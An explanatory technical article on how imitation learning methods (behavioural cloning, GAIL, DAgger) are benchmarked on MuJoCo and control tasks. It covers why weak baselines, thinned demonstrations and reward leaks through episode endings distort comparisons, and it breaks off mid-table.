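# Benchmarks for imitation learning: what common environments fail to show and what a better benchmark needs

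## How imitation learners are tested, and on which environments

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples. A robot arm learns to stack blocks from recordings of a person steering the arm, or a simulated car learns to drive from logs of steering and braking. The approach suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores every step, and the program finds a behaviour that scores well by trial and error. An imitation learner gets no reward, but researchers still compare imitation methods mostly on simulated tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning, because the reward function gives them a ready-made way to score the results.

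### The problem and its score

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, for example the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The learner observes the state, or a camera image of it, and picks an action a_t. A transition rule P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) then produces the next state, and a reward function r(s_t, a_t) assigns a numerical reward. The number of steps in an episode is the horizon, T, which is fixed in some environments and varies in others because success or failure ends the episode early.

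A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions, and its return is the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

J(π) = E[ r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

The learner never sees r. It has only demonstrations, which are state–action pairs from an expert π_E, and some methods use only the states. The expert may be a person or a trained policy. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) prefer the word "teacher" in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, because the definition doesn't require the demonstrator to be good at the task. The evaluator knows r and uses it to compute the quantity of interest, the gap J(π_E) − J(π) between expert and learner.

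### Three families of methods

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as supervised learning. It fits a policy to predict the expert's action from the observation, using a loss such as squared error for continuous actions or cross-entropy for discrete ones. Training needs only the expert data, so the learner does not act in the environment until the test.

Adversarial imitation also needs an environment to practise in, which in most research means a simulator. The best-known method is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced. It trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D takes a state–action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the learner's and low if it looks like the expert's. The policy then treats log D(s, a) as a cost and improves by reinforcement learning, which moves it towards pairs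 that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The two steps alternate, in search of a saddle point of

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where the discriminator pushes the expression up, the policy pushes it down, and H(π) is an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. The reasoning behind this is that return depends on a policy only through how often it visits each state–action pair. A learner with the same visiting frequencies as the expert has the same return under any reward function, including the hidden one.

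GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment during training. Based on the training settings that Ho and Ermon list, it used 1.5 million state–action pairs on CartPole (a simple balancing task), 25 million on each simulated walking robot with two or four legs, and 75 million on a humanoid. They describe this as comparable to what reinforcement learning needed to train the experts.

Interactive imitation requires an expert on call as well as an environment. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner starts by running a policy trained on demonstrations. The expert then labels the states the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, the new pairs join the dataset, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. This is awkward for human experts, who have to supply split-second control decisions for a machine they aren't steering.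 Gavenski and colleagues found less research on interactive imitation than on the other approaches and attributed this to the need for direct access to the demonstrator.

### Covariate shift and compounding error

Simulators and experts who give repeated feedback can reveal failures that held-out recordings miss. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a yellow light. In the recording, the action at almost every moment is the same as the one before, because a driver who is braking or accelerating usually continues to do so. A cloned policy whose inputs include the previous action can therefore predict the next one very well by repeating it, and can score well on held-out recordings while making little use of the light. On the road, the policy sooner or later brakes when it should not. That mistake becomes part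 of its next input, so it brakes again, and the car is soon in a situation that no demonstration covers.

Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches by its own actions. It causes compounding error, in which an early mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely, so total error grows faster than the length of the episode.

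A short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose each step is worth at most one point, the cloned policy errs with probability ε at every step while it is still on the expert's path, and after its first error it loses everything that remains. A first error at step t then costs up to T − t + 1 points, and the expected loss is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With T = 1,000 and one error in a thousand steps, that is a loss of about 500 points out of a possible 1,000. Spencer and colleagues restate the DAgger paper's general bound, T²ε, which also allows for errors concentrated at the start of the episode. The corresponding bound for DAgger is μTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. The recoverability constant, μ, is the most reward the learner can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If μ is one point,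 the same error rate leads to a loss of one point instead of 500.

These bounds describe the worst case, and a given environment may be far from it. A cloned policy that makes a mistake and recovers loses little performance, and practitioners have often found cloning effective. If errors do not compound on a benchmark, the more resource-intensive methods have no compounding errors to correct there, whatever their merits elsewhere.

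### The usual recipe

Most comparisons follow a procedure that Ho and Ermon used in 2016 on nine control tasks. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward function. They recorded trajectories from it and made datasets of several sizes, from 1 to 10 trajectories for the simplest tasks and up to 240 for the humanoid, with about 50 state–action pairs per trajectory. They then trained each imitation method on the same data with the same network architecture, ran the resulting policies for 50 episodes, and averaged the return. Finally they put all tasks on one scale:

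scaled return = (J(π) − J(random)) / (J(π_E) − J(random))

A policy that acts at random has a scaled return of 0, and the expert has 1. On Ant, a four-legged walker, the random policy had a return of −69.68 and the expert 4,228.37, a difference of 4,298.05. GAIL reached 3,186.80 from four trajectories, so its scaled return is (3,186.80 + 69.68) / 4,298.05, or 0.76. Scaled returns can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. An older method, game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, had a return of −5,743.81 on the same data, which scales to −1.32. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL outperformed the expert, with a scaled return of 1.08.

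This scale measures a learner relative to its expert, so the score depends on how good the expert was. Gavenski and colleagues give an example in which the best attainable return is 100 and a random policy gets 0. A learner with a return of 75 scores 1.0 if its expert also got 75, but 0.75 if its expert got 100. The score alone does not show how good the expert was. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) has a related problem. It uses the normalisation of D4RL, a public collection of datasets, and on that scale its demonstrators score 113 on Hopper, 88 on HalfCheetah, 107 on Walker2d and 117 on Ant. A learner that scores 100 has therefore beaten the demonstrator on HalfCheetah but fallen well short of it on Ant.

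Scores above 1 are also hard to interpret. *SD2AIL* (2025) reports a maximum return of 5,345 on Ant from a single demonstration, against 4,228 for the expert. An agent with that return runs very well, but it is less clear how well it imitates the expert. Gavenski and colleagues take a score above 1 as a sign that the demonstrations may not be ideal and that the learner may not have learned the behaviour it was shown.

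The recipe also affects how the three families compare. When the expert is a trained network, it can label any state at any time with almost no effort, and the simulator is already available. The test therefore barely reflects the requirements that make interactive and adversarial methods difficult to use in practice.

### The environments

Gavenski and colleagues found 66 environments in the papers they surveyed. Six of them account for more than 80% of all uses: Walker2d, Hopper, CartPole, MountainCar, HalfCheetah and a simulated robot arm. Another 42 appear only once. The researchers gathered the papers by following citations from two surveys, published in 2017 and 2021, so the count leans towards older work.

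They class five of the six favourites, all but the robot arm, as "validation" environments, which test whether a method can learn a task at all, without further complications. Several papers in their sample use only validation environments. The many rarely used environments raise a different problem. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that when each project builds its own manipulation task, researchers can tune the task like any other setting, and if their method fails on a hard version, they can present results on an easier one.

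The classic control tasks are small problems from the reinforcement learning literature, with a few numbers as input and two or three actions. The locomotion tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward a jointed body for moving forward. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a standard library for running both groups, and documents the tasks on pages such as *Cart Pole*, *Acrobot*, *Mountain Car*, *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant*. Atari, driving, manipulation and Minecraft tasks usually include camera or screen images in the input, and many manipulation tasks come with human demonstrations.

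| Environment | Observation | Actions | Episode ends at | Reward or score | Usual demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 numbers (cart and pole) | push left or right | pole past 12°, cart off the track, or 500 steps | +1 per step | trained policy |
| Acrobot | 6 numbers (two joints) | torque of −1, 0 or +1 | tip at target height, or 500 steps | −1 per step, 0 at the goal | trained policy |
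| MountainCar | 2 numbers (position, speed) | left, right or neither | car at the flag, or 200 steps | −1 per step | trained policy |
| Hopper | 11 numbers (one-legged body) | 3 joint torques | a fall, or 1,000 steps | +1 per healthy step, plus forward speed, minus a cost for large torques | trained policy |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers (two-legged body) | 6 joint torques | a fall, or 1,000 steps | as Hopper | trained policy |
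| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers (two-legged runner) | 6 joint torques | 1,000 steps, never earlier | forward speed, minus a cost for large torques | trained policy |
| Ant | 105 numbers (four-legged body) | 8 joint torques | torso too low or too high, or 1,000 steps | as Hopper, with an optional cost for contact forces | trained policy |
| Atari | screen images | joystick and button | game over | game score | human players or a trained policy |
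| CARLA with NoCrash | camera image, speed, route command | steering, throttle, brake | destination, crash or time limit | share of trips without a crash | the simulator's autopilot |
| robomimic | arm and object positions, or images | hand movement and gripper | success or step limit | success | people steering the arm |
| Meta-World | hand, object and goal positions, or images | hand movement and gripper | step limit | points for progress, plus a success flag | scripted controller |
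| RLBench | colour and depth images, joint state | choice of joint or hand commands | task completion or step limit | +1 on completion only | motion planner |
| CALVIN | images, joint state, written instruction | hand movement and gripper | step limit for each instruction; first failure ends the chain | instructions completed in a row | people steering the arm in free play |
| LIBERO | images, joint state, written instruction | hand movement and gripper | success or step limit | success | people steering the arm |
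| Minecraft | first-person image | keyboard and mouse | goal, death or time limit | items obtained; no reward in open-ended tasks | human players |

Thresholds determine what counts as a fall. Hopper's episode stops when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians. For Walker2d, the Farama Foundation sets a height range of 0.8 to 2.0 and also limits tilt. MushroomRL's source code for Ant, a re-implementation of the Gymnasium version, uses a range of 0.2 to 1.0. These endings carry information about the reward, unlike those in HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

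An environment can change between versions while keeping the same name. CartPole stopped at 200 steps in version 0 and stops at 500 in version 1, so a perfect score in an old paper would be mediocre now. Acrobot's limit also rose from 200 to 500, and its observations changed from raw joint angles to sines and cosines. Ho and Ermon list 111 observation numbers for Ant, while the current version has 105. Until recently, Hopper gave its bonus for staying healthy even on steps when the robot had fallen. Raw returns from different versions are therefore not comparable, and scaled returns are comparable only if the random policy, expert and learner all ran on the same version. Frozen public datasets help because they record the version. For example, Kallinteris's *expert v0* holds expert demonstrations for version 5 of HalfCheetah and lets a user rebuild the matching environment from the dataset.

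The manipulation suites are less uniform. RLBench has 100 hand-designed tasks, from reaching a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it. The arm starts each task with an empty gripper, so tasks that use a tool include picking it up. Each task has variations, such as a different target colour, and the objects' positions change between episodes. A motion planner generates the demonstrations from waypoints, so the supply is unlimited. LIBERO has four main suites of ten tasks each. Three vary the goal, the objects and the spatial layout separately, and the fourth contains long tasks.

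Recent practice splits in two. Papers that propose a new general-purpose imitation algorithm still go to MuJoCo locomotion:

- *BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with GAIL's experimental set-up and GAIL's expert demonstrations.
- *SD2AIL* and *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* use the same four tasks. The Ant expert in *SD2AIL* has the same score, to the nearest point, as Ho and Ermon's expert of 2016.
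- *FOCUS* (2026), from October 2026, uses Hopper, Ant and two humanoids in a different simulator, and reports return as a fraction of the expert's.

Four papers are no census, but they agree with the older count, and a decade after GAIL the tasks have barely moved.

Work on robots has used other environments. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested cloning for manipulation on four LIBERO suites and on 14 tasks from CortexBench, which includes five Meta-World tasks. *Quantization-Aware Imitation-Learning for Resource-Efficient Robotic Control* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used LIBERO for manipulation and NoCrash, at two traffic densities, for driving. Its manipulation policy was OpenVLA, a vision–language–action model, meaning a policy that connects visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical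 AI*). Park and colleagues put a typical policy for the D4RL locomotion tasks at 0.07 million parameters and OpenVLA at 7.6 billion. A ranking of methods on networks of the smaller kind is unlikely to carry over unchanged to the larger.

### What it means to tell methods apart

A benchmark distinguishes two methods when their scores differ by more than chance variation and the difference comes from how well they imitate. Scores vary by chance with the random initialisation of the networks, the choice of demonstrations and the starting states of the test episodes.

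The room for methods to differ on a benchmark is the gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of the simplest sound method, which in practice is behavioural cloning done with reasonable care. The ceiling is the best attainable score. If the floor is a scaled return of 0.2, the ceiling is 1.0, and two methods must differ by 0.1 before anyone can trust the difference, the gap has room for about eight distinguishable steps. If the floor is 0.95, the gap is only 0.05, which is too small for even one step.

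Whether an environment can distinguish imitation methods depends on which methods are compared and how much data they get. In the 2016 experiments on CartPole, GAIL and two older apprenticeship methods all scored exactly 200, the maximum for that version of the task, from a single demonstration and with no variation. Cloning scored lower, so the task separated it from the other three methods but could not rank those three. On the humanoid, with 80 demonstrations, GAIL scored 10,201 and the older methods scored 5,093 and 5,096. This separates GAIL from the older methods but not the older methods from each other, since their scores differ by three points and one has a standard deviation of 583.

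The same pattern appears in 2026. On Hopper, *FOCUS* reports scaled returns of 0.988, 0.983, 0.951 and 0.934 for the four best methods, which leaves very little room for improvement. On Ant, the top three methods scored 0.899, 0.883 and 0.818 with overlapping confidence intervals, while two others scored 0.459 and 0.349. The Ant results separate the top three from the other two but don't settle the order among the top three, which a table hides when it prints the highest number in bold.

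A wide gap can also mislead. For instance, if the way an episode ends reveals part of the reward, a method can score well without learning much from the demonstrations, and the benchmark then ranks methods by how much they benefit from this leak.

The floor is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because behavioural cloning needs no simulator time for training, but weak cloning baselines may have led researchers to underestimate it. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning already solved the commonly used benchmarks when model size was not restricted.

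## Measuring how well simple copying already does

The evidence for that claim comes from a few standard tasks. Spencer and colleagues followed the usual procedure for behavioural cloning, but used a large network and trained it for a long time. On the MuJoCo tasks, the policy had two hidden layers of 512 units and trained for 20 million optimisation steps. On the classic control tasks, one layer of 64 units and 100,000 steps were enough. Every policy learned from 25 expert trajectories, and the scores are averages over seven random seeds.

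| Environment | Expert | BC | BC relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 100% |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | 98% |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | 92% |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 | 92% |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 | 103% |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 80% |

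The last column is BC's return divided by the expert's. Returns in Acrobot and MountainCar are negative, so for those two the ratio uses how far each return is above the worst possible one (−500 for Acrobot and −200 for MountainCar).

Ant is the only task here where a method could improve much on BC, and even that is uncertain. BC fell 833 points short of the expert, but its scores varied by 1,801 points and the expert's by 1,081. If those are standard deviations over the seven seeds, the standard error of the difference is √((1,801² + 1,081²)/7), or about 794 points. A method that matched the expert would then be only about one standard error ahead of BC, and it would take about 25 seeds for the same gap to equal two standard errors. The shortfall is 296 points on Hopper (1.7 standard errors) and 147 points on Walker2d (0.6). Spencer and colleagues write that BC comes within the expert's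 error margin in nearly every case. By the expert's own margin, this holds for five of the seven tasks. The exceptions are Hopper and Walker2d, where there is still little room to improve on BC.

The same paper's appendix gives a different result for HalfCheetah. There the expert scores 4,515 and BC scores 4,388 ± 495, which is 97% of the expert's score instead of 103%. The other tasks that appear in both tables agree. BC is close to the expert in both tables, but its two HalfCheetah scores differ by 217 points, which is more than the gap between BC and the expert in either table.

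Spencer and colleagues also trained policies with the previous action as an extra input, the condition behind the braking failure described earlier. This lowered the return on Walker2d from 5,349 to 4,451 and on Ant from 3,353 to 2,919, with a very wide spread on both. The failure is serious in driving, but it hardly appeared on HalfCheetah and Acrobot, where the extra input made almost no difference, or on MountainCar and Reacher (a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target), where scores rose slightly.

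### Why earlier papers found that cloning failed

Ho and Ermon reported much lower scores for BC in 2016. As scaled returns, their results for different numbers of trajectories were:

| Task | BC, 4 | BC, 11 | BC, 18 | BC, 25 | GAIL, 4 | GAIL, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
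| Ant | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

With four trajectories, GAIL is far ahead on every task. The Walker results are odd, however, because BC scored 0.89 with 11 trajectories and 0.24 with 25, and more data from the same expert should not make a sound learner that much worse. Each of these scores comes from a single trained policy that ran for 50 episodes, so one bad training run could explain the drop.

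Training was also weaker than in the later experiments. Ho and Ermon used two hidden layers of 100 units, which gives about 12,500 parameters on HalfCheetah, compared with about 275,000 for two layers of 512. They held back 30% of each dataset and stopped training when the error on it stopped falling. With four trajectories of about 50 state–action pairs each, that left about 140 pairs for training and 60 for deciding when to stop. Spencer and colleagues blame weak optimisation and restricted model classes for BC's poor reputation. They say BC did reasonably well when they repeated the older experiments with stronger optimisation and different models, but they don't separate the two effects.

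The data also differed. A MuJoCo episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so keeping 50 pairs per trajectory leaves out most of the recording. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the procedure, which picks a random starting point among the first 20 steps and keeps every twentieth step from there. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues thinned their data in the same way because it makes the imitation task harder. With full trajectories, they wrote, BC gives results competitive with GAIL.

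So "25 trajectories" can mean very different amounts of data. Twenty-five complete HalfCheetah episodes contain 25,000 pairs, but thinning leaves about 1,250, little more than one complete episode.

### What thinning does to each method

If an environment has no randomness in its transitions and a test episode starts in the same state as a demonstration, a policy can reproduce the whole demonstration by copying its recorded actions in order. Each action leads to the next recorded state, so the policy never makes a first mistake from which errors could compound.

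Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, use this argument to explain why BC does well on MuJoCo locomotion. They cite two bounds on the gap between expert and learner, for environments with a finite number of states |S|, a horizon T and m complete demonstrations. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

random transitions: |S|T²/m  
deterministic transitions: |S|T/m

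In the deterministic case, the policy can lose reward only if the episode starts in a state that no demonstration started in. The chance of that is at most about |S|/m, and the loss is at most T. With 10 states, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 steps worth a point each, the deterministic bound is 100 points out of 1,000. The other bound is 100,000, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the value of the whole episode. A simulated robot has a continuum of states and never starts in exactly the same state twice, so the argument applies only loosely, though it helps that MuJoCo's transitions are almost deterministic and its episodes start within a small range of positions.

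Thinning removes the consecutive steps that simple copying relies on. After one copied action, the policy is in a state whose record is gone, and it has to guess for 19 steps before it comes near another recorded state. Thinning hurts an adversarial method much less. Its discriminator has to learn which state–action pairs the expert tends to visit, and 50 pairs spread evenly over an episode represent those fairly well. The policy can learn the steps in between by practising in the simulator.

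Li and colleagues tested this on ValueDICE, a 2020 method that uses the same matching idea as GAIL but can also learn from recordings alone. The original paper reported that ValueDICE beat BC without a simulator, using a single complete trajectory. Li and colleagues reproduced the result, but the training curves showed that BC did well early on and then got worse, which is ordinary overfitting. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, BC performed as well as ValueDICE and nearly matched the expert. ValueDICE already had its own built-in penalty and performed poorly without it, so the published gap had come from comparing a regularised method with an unregularised one.

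They then compared ValueDICE with DAC, a relative of GAIL from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that reuses old simulator experience, this time letting both methods use the simulator. On one complete trajectory, ValueDICE needed fewer interactions than DAC, but on ten thinned trajectories ValueDICE failed and DAC still worked. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on which of these two kinds of data a benchmark uses.

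Li and colleagues describe disconnected state–action pairs as common in practice. That may be true of some logs, but someone recording a person steering a robot arm could normally keep every step instead of every twentieth. Thinning reduces the amount of data and also removes consecutive steps, and only the first is a realistic shortage. Researchers can test learning from scarce data by providing fewer complete demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues warn against "contriving ways to handicap BC", and undeclared thinning fits that description.

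### Few demonstrations as a fair test

Collecting demonstrations takes money and human time, so needing fewer of them is a real advantage, and the case for adversarial methods rests largely on it. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) compared methods on HalfCheetah and Ant in the PyBullet physics simulator. With 25 trajectories, BC reached 97% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah (2,083 of 2,154) and 98% on Ant (2,526 of 2,585). On HalfCheetah, though, their own adversarial method, AdRIL, learned a strong policy from five trajectories, far fewer than BC needed. DAC shows the same advantage on MuJoCo with four trajectories and ten seeds, although those trajectories were thinned, and the way episodes end on Hopper gives some adversarial methods extra help.

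The same environment can therefore separate BC from AdRIL at five trajectories but not at 25. A researcher who reports only one data size can choose the one where a new method looks best. Reporting several sizes, with the number of pairs per trajectory, removes most of that freedom and makes clear how much data "one trajectory" contains. *SD2AIL* used 1, 4 and 16 trajectories and emphasises its one-trajectory results, but Li and colleagues showed that one complete trajectory can be enough for regularised BC to come close to the expert.

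The same report should state how many simulator steps each method used. AdRIL outperformed BC on HalfCheetah, but it practiced for 500,000 steps, while BC used none. Whether the improvement justifies the extra steps depends on the application. Simulator steps are easy to collect for a walking robot in MuJoCo but may be unavailable for a surgical robot.

Without a simulator, there is much less reason to expect any method to beat BC. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that any learner with only expert recordings will, in some environment, have a gap to the expert about as large as BC's worst-case gap. BC is therefore close to optimal in the worst case, though another method may still do better on a particular task. If a paper reports a large win over BC using only the same recordings, regularisation is the first thing to check.

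The adversarial method does not always beat BC when demonstrations are few, either. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on Reacher with four thinned trajectories, BC had a return of −11 and GAIL had −67, worse than a random policy's −43.

### Cloning as a baseline in recent work

The old impression of BC has lasted. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that GAIL consistently outperforms BC on the simulated humanoid, and that the 2016 paper shows the same trend across several continuous control domains. This is a fair summary of most of the 2016 results, but it leaves out that they came from thinned trajectories and small networks, and that BC needed less data than GAIL on Reacher.

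*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a better idea of where methods can still improve. It compares a new adversarial method with BC, GAIL and the more recent OPT-AIL, using 64 expert trajectories and three seeds. The new method only matched the best of the others on Hopper and Walker2d. It was clearly ahead on Humanoid, the hardest of the three tasks, where Ho and Ermon's BC had stayed below 60% of the expert even with 240 thinned trajectories. On the two easier tasks, the remaining difference is in simulator use. On Hopper, the new method used about 60,000 steps, against 210,000 for OPT-AIL. That reduction is useful, but comparing step counts only ranks adversarial methods against each other and cannot show that any of them imitates better than BC.

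*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test of how much tuning matters. It covers 162,864 policies trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. BC was often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but after tuning it moved to around the middle on continuous control. On Atari, a version of BC that trains only on a selected part of the data came first and plain BC came second. The study also left out datasets that every method solved trivially, which is the check this section recommends.

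All ten algorithms learn from fixed data, so the study excludes GAIL and DAgger and doesn't measure how much practice in a simulator would improve on BC. Many of the datasets come from mediocre demonstrators, which suits methods that learn from rewards. The results do show how easily poor tuning can distort the BC baseline. Scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations, and in 83% after outlying settings were removed. Running BC at one default setting with ten seeds therefore usually misses the larger source of variation. On continuous control, trying 25 to 50 settings gave most of the improvement, which is practical for BC because it takes little compute. The ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize than their scores did.

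Tuning an imitation learner by choosing the setting with the highest return uses the reward, which the learner is not supposed to have. This is acceptable for measuring a baseline if every competing method is also tuned on return, with the same number of attempts. Choosing by prediction error on held-out demonstrations avoids using the reward but can mislead, as a benchmark from November 2026 shows.

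*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) covers a table game in which a peg strikes a ball. BC policies trained on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps predicted the expert's held-out actions better with each increase in data, and the share of variation explained (R²) rose from 0.44 to 0.67. In play, however, they still finished about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert at every data size. With 80,000 steps, the policy tracked the ball, but its peg drifted to the walls, where it never went in the demonstrations. More data would normally close the gap if scarcity were the problem, so the task seems to leave room for methods that do better than BC.

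The room for improvement may be smaller than it looks. A difference of 0.015 goals per episode is one goal in about 67 episodes, so detecting an improvement takes many episodes. The policy network also had only two layers of 64 units. The experimenters had tuned the training settings, but BC's higher scores on MuJoCo came from combining larger networks with stronger optimisation, so a larger network would be worth trying here before attributing the remaining gap to covariate shift.

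### The floor, the ceiling and four requirements

Spencer and colleagues concluded that researchers should build benchmarks specifically for imitation, with four properties:

1. a repeatable environment for sequential decisions, as Gym and MuJoCo already provide;
2. a well-tuned expert policy, or a fixed set of demonstrations, that all researchers share;
3. a standard measure of how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states that the learner itself reaches;
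4. adjustable difficulty, so that the task is hard for BC but still feasible.

The existing tasks can meet the first three requirements. They fail the fourth because a large enough network can represent the expert's policy, so BC can recover it. The second and third requirements are also in tension. Measuring disagreement in the learner's own states requires knowing what the expert would have done there, which a fixed set of human recordings cannot provide. A benchmark that adopts the third requirement therefore needs an expert policy that anyone can run.

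They also argue that random and expert are the wrong reference points for pure imitation. The lower bound should be carefully optimised BC and the upper bound carefully optimised DAgger, because DAgger has the expert's corrections in the states where the learner goes wrong. A score on that basis would be

(J(π) − J(BC)) / (J(DAgger) − J(BC))

On Walker2d, for example, Spencer and colleagues published no DAgger score, so the ceiling is the expert's return of 5,496 and the floor is their BC result of 5,349. A new method with a return of 5,450 gets 0.99 on the usual scale, which looks near-perfect, but BC already gets 0.97. On the new scale the method gets 101/147, or 0.69. However, the standard error of the BC average is about 240 points, or 1.6 units on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. The 0.69 is therefore useless, because the gap between BC and the expert on this task is too small to rank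 methods, a problem the usual scale obscures.

DAgger's score is only an estimate of the ceiling. Adversarial learners sometimes get a higher return than the expert, as GAIL did on HalfCheetah, and DAgger cannot recover from a mistake that the expert could not recover from. DAgger is still worth running wherever the expert is a trained policy, because it guards against making a task too hard. Spencer and colleagues note that hiding part of the state from the learner is a quick way to make BC fail, but that it can make DAgger fail just as quickly. When both score badly, the low BC score is not evidence that a better imitation method would do any better.

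## Checking what the end of an episode reveals about the reward

An adversarial method can score above the BC floor without imitating the expert any better. It practises in the environment, and in many environments, when an episode ends reveals information about the hidden reward. CartPole ends when the pole falls, so longer episodes are better, while MountainCar ends when the car reaches the flag, so shorter episodes are better. Someone who knew the reward chose those endings, so a learner that responds to them gets part of the reward without learning it from the demonstrations.

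CartPole gives a reward of +1 on every step and MountainCar gives −1, so the end of the episode provides all the other information about the task. A learner only needs to find out whether the reward is positive or negative, and ordinary reinforcement learning can do the rest. The developers of imitation, a Python library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, describe this as learning a single bit. They add that success at this predicts very little about performance on real-world tasks, which seldom have such informative endings.

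### How the sign of a learned reward matters

In GAIL as Ho and Ermon wrote it, D is high for the learner's state–action pairs. Most later papers reverse this, so that D(s, a) is the probability that the pair came from the expert. With D in that sense, two rewards are common:

−log(1 − D), which is always positive  
log D, which is always negative

Both rewards rise as a pair looks more like the expert's, but they affect episode length in opposite ways. The reinforcement learning algorithm treats the time after an episode ends as worth zero. Continuing is therefore always better than stopping if every step's reward is positive, while stopping limits the loss if every step's reward is negative.

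The second effect can make falling over score better than perfect imitation. One example is Hopper with base-10 logarithms and a discount factor γ of 0.99, so each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. An agent that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert has D = 0.5 and gets −0.301 per step, for a discounted total of about −30 over 1,000 steps. An agent that falls after 10 steps, and looks so unlike the expert that D = 0.01, gets −2 per step but a discounted total of only about −19.

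The positive reward therefore helps the learner in CartPole, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where failure ends the episode, and hurts it in MountainCar, Acrobot and any reaching task that ends on success. The negative reward has the opposite effect. Neither reward benefits from episode length in HalfCheetah, where every episode runs for 1,000 steps.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, measured the effect by training GAIL with different reward formulas on the same five expert trajectories. The scaled returns include a third formula, from a method called AIRL, which can be positive or negative:

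| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The formula hardly matters on HalfCheetah and Reacher, but on the three robots that can fall, it determines whether the agent reaches expert performance or scores around zero. If two papers had proposed these formulas as rival methods, a comparison on Hopper would have shown scores of 1.01 and 0.00, even though the data and the rest of the algorithm were the same.

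The AIRL formula fails here even though its rewards can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. The reinforcement learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, another walking task, Wang found that the AIRL formula did well with TD3 and poorly with PPO.

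Wang concluded that the bias towards long episodes may be less widespread than people imagine. The choice of tasks could explain that result, because the bias helps on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, so nobody would see it as a problem there. But an always-positive reward isn't enough on its own for these robots. Wang also tried the reward e^D, which is at least 1 on every step, even when the behaviour is nothing like the expert's. Agents trained with it scored only 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and −0.01 on Ant.

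BC cannot use the leak at all. It learns from individual state–action pairs and has no reward to add up, so the length of an episode never enters its training. The same is true of DAgger. A comparison of BC with GAIL on Hopper therefore gives GAIL information that BC has no way to use. (Early endings also make a fall unrecoverable, which is a separate problem.)

### A worked example with three states

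Kostrikov and colleagues use a tiny environment to show how a positive reward can lead a learner away from the expert. State 1 leads to state 2. From state 2, the agent can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes 1 → 2 → goal, while the learner loops back once and goes 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal.

For a given move, a fully trained discriminator outputs D = p_E / (p_E + p_L), where p_E is the fraction of the expert's steps that use that move and p_L is the same fraction for the learner.

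| Move | Expert's steps | Learner's steps | D | −log₁₀(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
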